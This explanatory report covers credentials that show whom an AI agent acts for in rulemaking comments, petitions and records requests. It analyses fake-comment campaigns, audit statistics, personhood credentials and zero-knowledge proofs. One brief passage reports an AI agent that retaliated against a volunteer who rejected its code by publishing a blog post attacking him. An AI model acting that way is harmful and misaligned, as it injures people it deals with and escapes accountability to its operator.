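# Credentials for AI agents that act for real people in public processes

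## Agents, principals and sockpuppets: the problem and its terms

Credentials for AI agents are digital statements that let a government agency, an online platform or a court check whom a piece of software is acting for. They matter because people now give official business to AI agents, which are AI systems that act with limited supervision, for example by filling in forms or sending messages. An agent can comment on a proposed regulation, request public records, apply for a benefit or prepare court papers. The receiving body is the agency, platform or court that must decide whether to accept what the agent produces. Its staff often have little more than the text and a name on which to base that decision.

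Suppose a regional air-quality agency proposes a clean-air rule and receives two public comments on it. One is from Maria, who cannot type. She told her AI agent what she thought of the rule, and the agent wrote a comment, read it back to her and, once she agreed, submitted it under her name through the agency's web form. A public-affairs firm sent the other comment, using the name and address of a local man who has never heard of the rule. Both comments are three neat paragraphs drafted by a language model, and both carry the names of real residents, so an official who compares them cannot tell which one a resident meant to send.

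Maria is a principal, the real person for whom an agent acts. Her agent is an authorized delegate, a status that requires the principal to exist, to have consented, and to have allowed the act in question. Maria's neighbour is not a principal, and the comment in his name comes from a sockpuppet, an identity presented as an independent person but controlled by someone else. The controller may have invented the name or taken it from a real person without consent.

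### Why "did AI write this?" is the wrong test

A comment under a person's name can originate in four ways. The person may write it herself, she may have an authorized agent write it, somebody else may use her name without her consent, or she may not exist.

Both kinds of sockpuppet appeared in bulk five years before ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, took comments on repealing its net neutrality rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that contractors for a broadband industry campaign had submitted 8.5 million fake comments under real consumers' names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). On the other side of the dispute, a 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments under made-up names.

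| How the comment comes about | Could AI have drafted it? | Does the named person exist? | Did she authorize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident writes for herself | Yes | Yes | Yes, by sending it |
| Maria's agent writes for her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A firm uses a neighbour's name | Yes | Yes | No |
| A firm invents a resident | Yes | No | Nobody exists to do so |

The AI column has the same entry in every row, so even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not help the agency determine whether a comment was authorized. It would flag Maria's comment and pass fake letters that a firm's employees wrote by hand. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months, makes much the same point on legal grounds. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how US agencies make rules, requires only that the commenter be a "person", whatever tool drafted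 the words. It is therefore unclear what an official should do with an alert that a comment looks machine-made. AI drafting also helps people who would otherwise stay out of the process, which is a good reason not to count it against a comment. *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (Revesz, 2024), written when Revesz ran the White House's regulatory office, gives the example of a newcomer to rulemaking who uses generative AI to draft a comment.

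Official definitions keep the two matters apart, though not perfectly. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), defines a comment as computer-generated if software rather than a human produced its substance, and as falsely attributed if it bears the name of someone who "did not submit" it. Read literally, the second definition covers Maria's comment, because her agent submitted it. Revesz used a better definition, under which a comment is falsely attributed if it is sent in the name of a person who did not consent. Maria consented and her neighbour did not, and the definition of a sockpuppet also depends on consent.

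A human-only rule accepts or counts only what a human being submits directly. H.R. 9643, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would require agency heads to verify, as far as possible, whether each electronic comment "has been submitted by a human being". A human-only rule would exclude Maria's comment but accept those of a clerk who spends the day typing other people's names into the form. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examined cases in which AI-generated text swamped public services. In 87% of them, people submitted a language model's text by hand, as Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reported, and the researchers found no evidence yet of autonomous agents navigating government portals. A human-only rule would therefore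 have allowed the submissions in most of these cases.

Labels and watermarks on AI content are inadequate for a related reason. As the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta points out in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, they authenticate the content but do not identify the actor. She distinguishes an agent that acts as a person, which is impersonation, from one that acts on behalf of a person and one that acts instead of a person, substituting its own judgment for that person's. In the last case, it can be unclear whether the person authorized the act. If Maria had told her agent only to "look after my interests on air quality", and the agent had decided by itself to oppose the rule, there would be a real principal and some sort of consent, but it would be hard to argue that she had authorized this comment. The answer would depend on scope, the limits of what an agent may do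 for its principal.

### Four questions

A useful check has to establish up to four things: whether a real person is behind the agent, whether that person authorized this act, which agent is acting, and whether the receiving body has already counted that person.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses most of this problem. It argues that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user gave it the permissions it needs, and it builds a framework of three digital tokens on that idea. The list does not include counting, which hardly matters for booking a flight, one of the paper's examples, but sometimes matters a great deal in public life.

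The questions are separate because a message can pass one and fail another. Maria's neighbour exists, so the firm's comment passes a check for a real person, even one that matches his name and address to official records. It fails only when somebody asks whether he authorized it. Staff at Southern California's South Coast air district asked a small sample of supposed commenters that question, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. If Maria allowed her agent to comment on the clean-air rule and it also signed a petition, she is real and the agent is hers, but the signature is outside the scope of her authorization. A comment sent after revocation, the withdrawal of an authorization or credential before it expires, is also unauthorized.

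Knowing which agent acted matters most when something goes wrong. DiResta recounts that a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected code an AI agent had offered to a software project, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him personally. Whoever deployed the agent was in theory responsible, but Shambaugh wrote that "finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible". An agency that receives a thousand garbled comments from one faulty product has a similar problem unless it can trace them to an operator.

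As for counting, Maria might dictate a comment to her agent on Monday, forget, and have a second agent send another on Friday. Both would be genuine and authorized, and she would still be one person. DiResta's name for the large-scale version is "Sybil collapse": once one human can field a thousand convincing agents, systems that treat each participant as a distinct individual stop working. ("Sybil" is the security engineers' word for an attack with many false identities.)

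Personhood credentials, delegation tokens and agent identifiers each establish something different, and none can replace another. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person, and distinct from other holders within one issuer's system, without revealing who they are. A delegation token is a signed digital record of which person allowed which agent to do what, and until when. An agent identifier is a checkable label for a particular AI agent, its operator or its software. Proof that Maria is a real person, for example, does not show that she asked an agent to do anything.

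### What each public process needs

Few receiving bodies need all four answers. What they need depends largely on whether they weigh arguments or count people.

Comments on proposed rules matter mainly for their arguments. US agencies must invite "data, views, or arguments" on most proposed rules, and courts require them to respond to comments that raise a significant issue. Practice seems to bear this out. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to match their claims to the text of the rules. Roughly 30% of commenters brought specialized knowledge. When a comment was matched to a provision that the agency later modified, the agency copied the commenter's wording directly into the rule in 10.8% of cases; for newly added provisions the figure was 26%. An objection to an emissions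 formula is equally sound whoever sends it, so the sender's identity often need not matter for comments of this kind. Identity does matter when the comment is testimony. If Maria describes how the air affects her own breathing, the comment's value depends on whether she exists and breathes that air. ACUS notes that false attribution can diminish a comment's worth when the commenter claims knowledge of a situation.

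Agencies and their advisers disagree about whether the number of comments should matter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* says that "the comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters, but also that public support or opposition "may help guide important public policies". ACUS declined to address what weight, if any, numbers should have, and one of its senior fellows, Richard Pierce, worried that its advice would feed a "widespread but mistaken public belief" that commenting is a vote. Campaigners evidently think volume is worth paying for. The FCC alone accounts for 30.6 million of the comments that Spangher and colleagues collected, nearly three-quarters of the total. Whatever its official guidance says, an agency can do without a check on double counting only if its decision-makers really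 do ignore volume.

For records requests, by contrast, the requester's identity matters little. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), "any person" may ask for federal records, as the Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Reference Guide* explains, and a public document is the same whoever asks for it. The problem is workload. Federal requests rose to 1.5 million in 2024, nearly double the number five years earlier, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) attributes part of the rise to automated systems. Early in 2026 the FOIA Advisory Committee (2026) surveyed people who handle such requests, 193 of whom were eligible to complete the questionnaire. The committee's slides from that May list signs staff use to recognize AI-generated requests, including formal or overly complex wording, identical language and speed. These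 are guesses about drafting, with all the weaknesses described above. One of the listed remedies is to require human requesters.

The rules are different when a person requests her own file. On a Department of Justice form for this purpose, the requester declares her identity under penalty of perjury and can also authorize the release of "any and all information relating to me" to another person. This is already a written form of delegation, but a very broad one, because a helper who needs a single document is authorized to receive all of her information.

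A benefits office pays only a named person who meets its conditions, so anonymous proof that an applicant is human is no use to it. The office also has good reason to check that an agent is authorized, since an agent that misstates Maria's income may lose her the benefit or leave her with a debt. For a petition, the signatories' identities may matter little as long as they are entitled to sign, but each must be a real person who signs only once. A thousand signatures from one person's agents show only that person's support.

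A court needs to know whom to hold responsible if a filing cites cases that do not exist or states false facts. It can judge the argument on its merits, and it does not decide cases by counting filings. Knowing who is responsible matters more as the volume of submissions grows. In one German social court case that Schmitz and colleagues examined, the submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

### Signatures, hashes and credentials

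The instruments for answering the four questions share a small technical vocabulary. The definitions here follow the *Glossary* that accompanies the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025).

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find two different files that produce the same string. If Maria's agent records the hash of the comment she approved, and somebody later changes "support" to "oppose", the agency can detect the change by computing the hash again, because the altered text will produce a different one.

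A digital signature ties a text to a key. Maria's phone holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The phone signs the comment with the private key, and the agency uses the public key to check that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this text. The signature does not hide the content or prevent replay. A copy of a signed authorization passes the same check when sent again, so designers add an expiry date or a single-use number. More basically, a signature does not prove who holds the key. The firm can create a key pair in a moment, attach the neighbour's name to it, and produce valid signatures.

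Somebody therefore has to vouch for the link between a key and a person. A credential does this. It is a statement about someone or something, signed by an issuer, that a receiving body can check. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the World Wide Web Consortium's standards, describes three roles. The issuer, such as a university certifying a degree, makes the statement. The holder, such as the graduate, keeps it and presents it. The verifier, such as an employer's computer system, checks it. In Maria's case, a state licensing office might issue a credential, her phone would hold it, and the air agency would verify it. The credential need not reveal much about her. One of NIST's examples of a limited statement, "currently residing in this district", would satisfy the agency without giving it her street address. The consortium's standards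 also let an issuer publish which credentials it has suspended or revoked.

Verification establishes who issued the credential and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the issuer was right. If the licensing office gave Maria's credential to an impostor, every check would still succeed. With a delegation token, Maria herself can be the issuer. She signs the statement, her agent holds it, and the agency verifies it. The agency then has to trust that the signing key is Maria's, so it still relies on whoever vouched for her.

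Authentication and authorization are easy to confuse. To authenticate is to prove control of something, such as a key or a password, that belongs to a particular account. Authorization concerns what the authenticated party may do, and the word is used in two ways in this field. In NIST's glossary, to authorize is to decide to grant access, and the receiving body makes that decision. When Maria authorizes her agent, she makes the decision, and the agency can only look for evidence of it. An agent that logs in with Maria's password authenticates as Maria. The agency's system then records that Maria visited the site and left a comment, but it contains no record of the agent or of what she had told it to do.

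## What past comment campaigns show about existing checks

The clean-air rule in Maria's story has a real counterpart in Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift the region from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for some of the gas appliances they sold, and the agency estimated that the change would save about 2,500 lives. Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments, but the agency received more than 20,000 opposing these rules before the vote, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*.

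The comments were emails sent through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that markets an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, but he did not answer the Los Angeles Times's questions about who paid for the campaign. In a sponsored article in a campaign-industry magazine, Klink credited the emails with "turning the tide". Insiders at the agency also thought the emails had influenced the board, but nobody has shown that they decided the vote. The board was under other pressures, as Government Technology notes in its reprint of the Times's investigation. Klink counted almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on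 gas appliances.

Agency staff grew suspicious partly because one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written, and several messages came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. These oddities are worth following up, but they do not show whether the residents consented. A platform might well use one address to send letters for everyone who asked it to, and a faulty template can garble a letter that a resident wanted to send.

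CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical". The agency's review of language patterns and metadata was also inconclusive, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Clevinger's denial concerns how the letters were drafted and doesn't address whether the people named on them consented. He came closest to addressing consent when he earlier described "aggressive" outreach to more than half a million people in the company's database. On those figures, about one person in 25 would have had to agree to a letter, which is not implausible. If CiviClick kept a log of who agreed, when, and to what text, it could resolve much of the dispute by producing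 it.

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, 2026). A month later, 22 state and local elected officials sent a similar request to both offices and three more district attorneys, covering two alleged "astroturf" campaigns, which simulate grassroots support (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and an opinion piece carried by ArcaMax was still calling for one in April. The agency has considered a secure comment portal and a human-verification requirement.

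### What five replies can prove

The best evidence on consent comes from the agency's follow-up. Its cybersecurity team contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments and asked whether they had sent the comment or authorized someone else to. The question was well chosen because a principal like Maria could truthfully answer yes. Of the five people who replied, two confirmed their letters and three had no knowledge of them.

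If the three were right, at least three of the comments came from sockpuppets. They may not all have been right, since a person who tapped "agree" on a text message can forget it. Five answers are also too few to conclude that 60% of the comments were unauthorized. Even if the five were a random draw from all 20,000 comments, the 95% confidence interval for the unauthorized share would run from roughly 15% to 95%, or about 3,000 to 19,000 comments. If the true share were at the lower end, three or more denials among five people would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare.

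Even this range accounts only for sampling error. The response rate was about 3%, and people who reply may differ from those who don't. Someone whose name was misused, for example, may have more reason to reply than someone who did send the comment. Three denials and two confirmations would be the expected result even if only 17 of the 172 comments (about 10%) were unauthorized, provided that people whose names were misused were about 14 times as likely to reply as the others. The bias could also run the other way, because invented people never reply. Without any assumption about the 167 who did not reply, the unauthorized share could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. The agency was right to say that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

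Sending more emails of the same kind would not have helped much. At a 3% response rate, 2,000 emails would bring in about 60 replies and a much narrower interval, but that interval might be centered on the wrong number.

A designed audit would instead start with a small random sample and keep contacting everyone in it, by telephone, letter or visit, until nearly all had answered. If a share *p* of all submissions is unauthorized, the probability that *n* random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 5% unauthorized and 60 checks, the chance of missing every one is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the audit has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

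| Unauthorized share | Number among 20,000 comments | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,000 | 14 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 |

Sixty checks are about as informative for a docket (the public file of a proceeding) with two million comments as for one with 20,000. If all 60 people confirm their comments, the agency can be 95% confident that the unauthorized share is below about 5%. Measuring that share precisely takes more checks than detecting a problem. For example, three denials among 60 answers would only narrow it to between 1% and 14%.

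The requirement that everyone in the sample answer is hard to meet. If 50 of the 60 confirm and the other ten cannot be found, up to a sixth of the sample may still be unauthorized, and those ten are the most likely to be invented people. An audit also assesses only the batch as a whole and cannot identify unauthorized comments outside the sample. A batch-level assessment may be enough for an agency deciding how far to trust a campaign's volume, but not for an office validating a petition, which must decide whether each signature counts.

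### An unchecked claim to represent 999,999 people

South Coast's staff had names they could call, but until September 2026 regulations.gov, the website through which most US federal agencies take comments, let a commenter claim to represent other people just by entering a number. The form for attaching a file included a question about whether the file contained comments from more than one person or entity. Anyone who answered yes could enter a figure from 1 to 999,999, and the site added it to the docket's public count of comments received.

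In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), Chris Marcum and Abigail Haddad describe testing the comment count on a docket of the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land. The count was 310 on the morning of July 16, 2026. They submitted one comment with an attachment, entered 999,999 as the number of comments, and found a total of more than a million the next day. The title refers to a proposed rule on federal grants from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), for which many news outlets had reported half a million comments. By October, OMB had posted 164,654 comments, while the site still showed 496,606 received.

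The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4, 2026. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, dated the change by comparing archived copies of the site's code. A copy from 12:15 p.m. that day includes the question, but one saved three hours later does not. The old totals remain uncorrected. An aircraft maintenance order for one Airbus model shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anyone inflated that figure, though they can think of no other explanation. Some agencies post one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones, so a large gap is not always suspicious. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, most counts of received and posted comments were close, so greatly inflated claims seem to have been rare.

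The field presumably existed because an association that gathers 4,000 members' letters into one file speaks for more people than a lone commenter. But the number it entered was a claim of representation that nobody checked. The site did not require the members' names or evidence that they existed and had agreed. An AI agent that signs a comment "on behalf of Maria" makes the same sort of claim about one person, and a receiving body that accepts it without checking repeats the mistake.

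Removing the field also has a drawback. One reader of the July post reported auditing every attachment between 2005 and 2020 that was said to contain more than 99 comments, and finding inflated numbers only from groups that were not legitimate organizations. The reader argued that established organizations have reputations to protect, and that if they can no longer file in bulk, they will send their members to the site one by one and swamp the docket. The reader proposed accepting bulk filings only from organizations that supply something like a tax number. This would improve on the old field by giving the agency somebody to hold responsible for a false total, but the agency would still have to take the organization's word that its members had consented.

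### Washington State's sign-in list

Inflated counts do more damage when people submit only a position, with no written comment. Before a committee hearing in Washington State's legislature, for example, anyone can use an online form to sign in "pro" or "con" on a bill. In February 2026, a bill to tax incomes above $1 million broke the record for such sign-ins. By the day before its hearing in the House Finance Committee, more than 100,000 sign-ins were against it and fewer than 10,000 were in favour or neutral, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026).

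Victoria Hunt, a state senator who was co-sponsoring the bill, was listed among its opponents. So was Adam Glickman, an officer of a union that supported it, whom somebody had signed in at 4:32 a.m. on a Thursday. Both said they had not given permission, according to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026). The form collected a name, an address and contact details, but apparently nobody verified them. KVI (2026), a Seattle radio station, describes only one other safeguard, a checkbox to confirm that the user is not a bot.

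Nearly 200 people complained to lawmakers. Staff then ran what the committee's chair, April Berg, called "a quick control f" for repeated names, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. Berg announced at the hearing that an initial review had found more than 19,000 duplicates, the Everett Post reported. A heading on FOX 13 Seattle's page refers to more than 19,000 "fake" sign-ins, which is a different claim. A repeated name can mean that one person clicked twice or that two residents share a name, and a name misused only once produces no duplicate. Berg's written statement, in Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026), blurs the distinction by citing tens of thousands of instances of "fraudulent or duplicate data".

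The duplicates don't explain the margin either. Invest in Washington Now, a group that supported the tax, counted more than 22,000 of them for the House hearing. Even if all of them opposed the tax and staff removed them, nearly 80,000 opposing entries would remain, against fewer than 10,000 in support.

Some sign-ins supporting the tax may also have been irregular. *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, analyses the 123,289 entries on the public list the evening before the hearing. On February 20, 934 sign-ins in favour arrived between 1 and 6 a.m., and 86% of the names on them never appeared during the day. The blogger's simulations, which drew names at random from all supporters, predicted that only about 14% would be missing. This comparison is weak because most people sign in only once, so the names of genuine night-time supporters would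 usually be missing from the daytime sign-ins too.

Chance could explain why no name occurred twice among the 934, which the blogger also found telling. If supporters' names came from a pool of 300,000 equally common ones, a group of that size would contain one or two repeats on average, and none about a quarter of the time. The burst of activity at that hour still needs an explanation, but a public list without network addresses can't supply it. The post's main conclusion, that about 90,000 "legitimate" opponents remain after the anomalies are removed, is also flawed. The count includes any distinct name that appears at least once in daytime, so it would include names an impersonator used during office hours.

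It is unclear whether AI played any part. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, describes the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. The Washington Senate Republican Caucus, in *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill*, rejects talk of bots as false and insulting. The form required so little that people could have abused it without AI. The House's chief clerk opened an investigation and promised to improve the system, and the attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

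A random audit would suit this dispute well. Supporters could have outnumbered opponents only if nearly nine in ten of the opposing names were false, and a dozen completed calls to randomly chosen opponents would be enough to test a claim that extreme. The calls would show how many people on the list had agreed to be there, but not what the state as a whole thought. KUOW points out that sign-ins mostly measure how well interest groups can organize, but lawmakers still cite them. The Senate's Republican leader called an earlier tally of more than 60,000 a sign of "overwhelming opposition".

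### Why automated filters miss consent

Calling people is slow, so agencies look for a filter that can process every submission. The oldest such filter matches similar texts, and it worked fairly well on the net neutrality comments of 2017. The FCC received 22 million comments on its proposed repeal, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, and nearly three-quarters of them were fakes from the industry campaign or the student. About six years later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that regulators uncovered a large number of bot comments only because hundreds of thousands of them were so alike.

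Language models removed that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a model far weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's application to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes. He submitted them through the federal government's website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received, and later withdrew them. His paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, also describes a test in which people trying to tell the machine-written comments from others were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A year later researchers sent some 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. People wrote half of them, and GPT-3, an early large language model also far weaker than today's, wrote the rest. According to the Brennan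 Center, legislators answered both kinds at statistically indistinguishable rates on three issues, and answered the machine-written emails only about 2% less often on the other three.

Agencies can now detect little of this, as the example of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, shows. *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how the IRS handles public comments. A proposed rule on digital assets had drawn 44,821 comments, and some commenters said they had used AI. IRS officials told the auditors that AI makes duplicates harder to find because it writes different comments for each person even when they are all making the same point. The agency has software that groups near-identical texts, and it helped with the digital-asset comments. But officials had used it on only about five proposed rules, partly because loading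 the comments and setting up accounts takes so long that manual review is sometimes quicker. In January 2026 they said they had no way to identify comments written with AI. The IRS also had no policy on those or on mass comments, and GAO recommended that it write one.

Text matching can't show whether the people named in a comment campaign agreed to take part, and better software would not change that. When the IRS proposed rules for a clean-hydrogen tax credit, interest groups gave their members templates to use, and the docket grew to 29,989 comments. If the members chose to send those letters, the identical wording is no reason to distrust them. But a firm that takes names from a marketing list can have a model write a different letter for each one. Matching does help staff find campaigns and avoid reading the same argument repeatedly.

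Detectors of machine-written text have a poor record. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of limited accuracy. Even an accurate detector would not show whether the person named had consented, and it would have no text to examine on a list like Washington's, where people register a position without writing anything.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and checkboxes that websites use to keep out bots, test whether a human is at the keyboard. Regulations.gov uses a version of Google's reCAPTCHA that begins with a checkbox and monitors the user's behaviour for signs of automation. Machines can pass it. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported that their image-recognition models solved 100% of that version's picture challenges. A campaign can also pay services whose workers solve the puzzles by hand. The Unmitigated Risk post quotes prices of $1 to $3 per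 thousand submissions, so 20,000 comments would cost $20 to $60. Like a human-only rule, CAPTCHAs let a hired stranger through but may block Maria's honest agent. The puzzles are also an obstacle for some disabled people.

Email confirmation comes closer to checking whether the named person sent a comment, because the agency emails the address given and asks the recipient to click a link. This would catch a careless impersonator who gives the real person's address. In North Carolina in 2025, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, sent through CiviClick, and learned that the people named as senders knew nothing about them. A more careful firm would give a real person's name with an email address it had created, then click the link itself. The agency could prevent this by writing to an address from its own records, but it has none for most commenters. GAO noted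 in 2019 that US law does not require people who comment on proposed rules to disclose identifying information.

Silence is harder to interpret than a reply, and 167 of the 172 people did not answer South Coast's follow-up, which was in effect a late confirmation request. If the agency had discarded every unconfirmed comment, it would have thrown out those 167 without knowing how many residents had meant to send theirs. A request that arrives within seconds of a submission would surely get more answers, though some people would still miss it. And if Maria has let her agent read her email, the agent can click the link itself. The agency would then know that somebody or something with access to her mailbox had responded, but not whether she had approved the comment.

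## Proving that a real person stands behind an agent, and counting her once

Email addresses are free, so a count of them measures effort rather than support. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows that the same problem affects networks of computers that cooperate without a central operator. Without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" about the participants' resources and coordination.

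If the air agency made every commenter's device solve a computing puzzle, the puzzle would have to be easy enough for the oldest phone in the district. A firm with 1,000 times that phone's computing power could then pass as 1,000 residents. The test would work only if everyone had similar machines and solved the puzzle at the same time. If they could solve it at different times, one machine could solve it for many names in turn. A fee has the same weakness. At $1 a comment, a company could submit 20,000 comments for $20,000, while the charge would keep some poorer residents from commenting.

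Counting AI agents instead of people would be no better. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on agents and blockchains, points out that anyone can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct entities. The agency therefore has to count the people behind the agents, and it needs an issuer to vouch for them. The issuer must check that each applicant is a real person and that it has not already given her a credential. It should also check periodically that she still controls her credential.

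### Government logins

The most familiar issuer is a government that gives each resident one account under her legal name. Before opening the account, officials do identity proofing, which means they look for the one record that matches the applicant, check that her documents are genuine, and confirm that she is the person they describe. India's Aadhaar is the largest system that does this with biometrics (measurements of the body). According to GARP, an association of risk managers, Aadhaar has enrolled more than 1.3 billion residents and given each a 12-digit number. It identifies them by name, address, date of birth, fingerprints and iris scans.

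Such a login makes counting easy. The agency's system stores the account number with each comment and counts each number once, however many agents Maria uses.

Checking someone's identity remotely is harder than it used to be. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, warn that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of people holding up their passports. A passport with a chip is harder to fake because the chip carries data signed by the state. Many American ID cards have no chip, so a website has to judge a photo or video instead.

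A login also lets the agency see who made each comment. An agency usually does not need to know this when it collects comments on a rule, and a gas company's employee who supports the clean-air rule may prefer to keep her name out of the file. These systems were not designed to hide a person's identity from the body she is dealing with. For example, when Estonians sign contracts online with their national ID card, the card identifies the signer.

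### The EU's digital identity wallet

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds signed credentials and lets the user choose which facts to show. EU law requires every member state to offer at least one, free to individuals, by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three countries had done so by mid-September. On 2 December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

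*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) explains why even a finished wallet would not yet let an agency count people without being able to recognize them. Each wallet holds a signed identity record, which must be unique within the member state. A website can ask for the record without asking for any of the facts in it. The wallet then returns the state's signature and a proof that the phone holds the matching key. According to a Commission paper, this would be enough to show that the user is human. But the signature is the same each time, so two websites that compare signatures can recognize the same person. If wallets carried many copies of the record and used each one once, websites could not match visitors among themselves, but a website that colluded with the issuer still could.

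The law also requires wallets to create a separate pseudonym for each website on request. In the current design, a user can hold several pseudonyms at one website, or delete one and get another, so a website cannot count people by their pseudonyms. The Commission has discussed a limited version as a defence against troll farms, and its technical planners think one will eventually be necessary, but no wallet release includes it.

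Cryptographers have published a way to prove possession of the record without showing it, which takes less than a second on a phone. The proof still reveals at least one fact about the user, and the EU's reference app does not switch the method on. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

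An American air agency could not use this wallet. A European one would face the further step of registering, which any organization must do from 24 December before it can request data from a wallet.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential does not include the holder's name. Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, set two requirements for it. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to link her uses of it at different services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

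Suppose Maria enrols with an issuer that relies on passports. The issuer checks that the passport is genuine and hers, and that nobody has used its number to enrol before. Her phone then generates a secret and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys. The issuer adds the passport number to a separate list of used numbers, without recording which key went with it. It also must not record when it made each entry, because anyone could use the times to match keys to passport numbers.

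Other issuers might scan a fingerprint or an iris. Nearly everyone could enrol that way, but the issuer would handle sensitive data, and users would have to trust its scanner. In a "web of trust", existing members vouch for new ones. This can be good evidence that a person exists, but it is poor evidence that she has enrolled only once, since her colleagues might vouch for one enrolment and her relatives for another without either group knowing about the other.

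When Maria comments, the agency needs to know that she holds a valid credential. If she showed her public key, every website could recognize her by it. Her phone instead uses a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Schnorr's protocol is a simple example. Maria's secret is a number *s*, and her public key is *y* = *g*^*s*, computed in a form of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work back from *y* to *s*.

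1. The phone picks a fresh random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*^*r*.
2. The agency replies with a random number *c*, the challenge.
3. The phone returns *z* = *r* + *cs*.
4. The agency checks that *g*^*z* = *t* × *y*^*c*.

An impostor could choose a *t* that works for one challenge she has guessed in advance. But if she could answer two different challenges, *c*₁ and *c*₂, with the same *t*, she could calculate *s* from her answers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, as (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*c*₁ − *c*₂). So only someone who knows *s* can reliably pass. The agency doesn't learn *s*, because the random *r* masks it.

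In this simple version, the agency still learns which public key is Maria's. A personhood system needs a more elaborate proof that the phone holds the secret matching *some* key on the issuer's list, without revealing which one.

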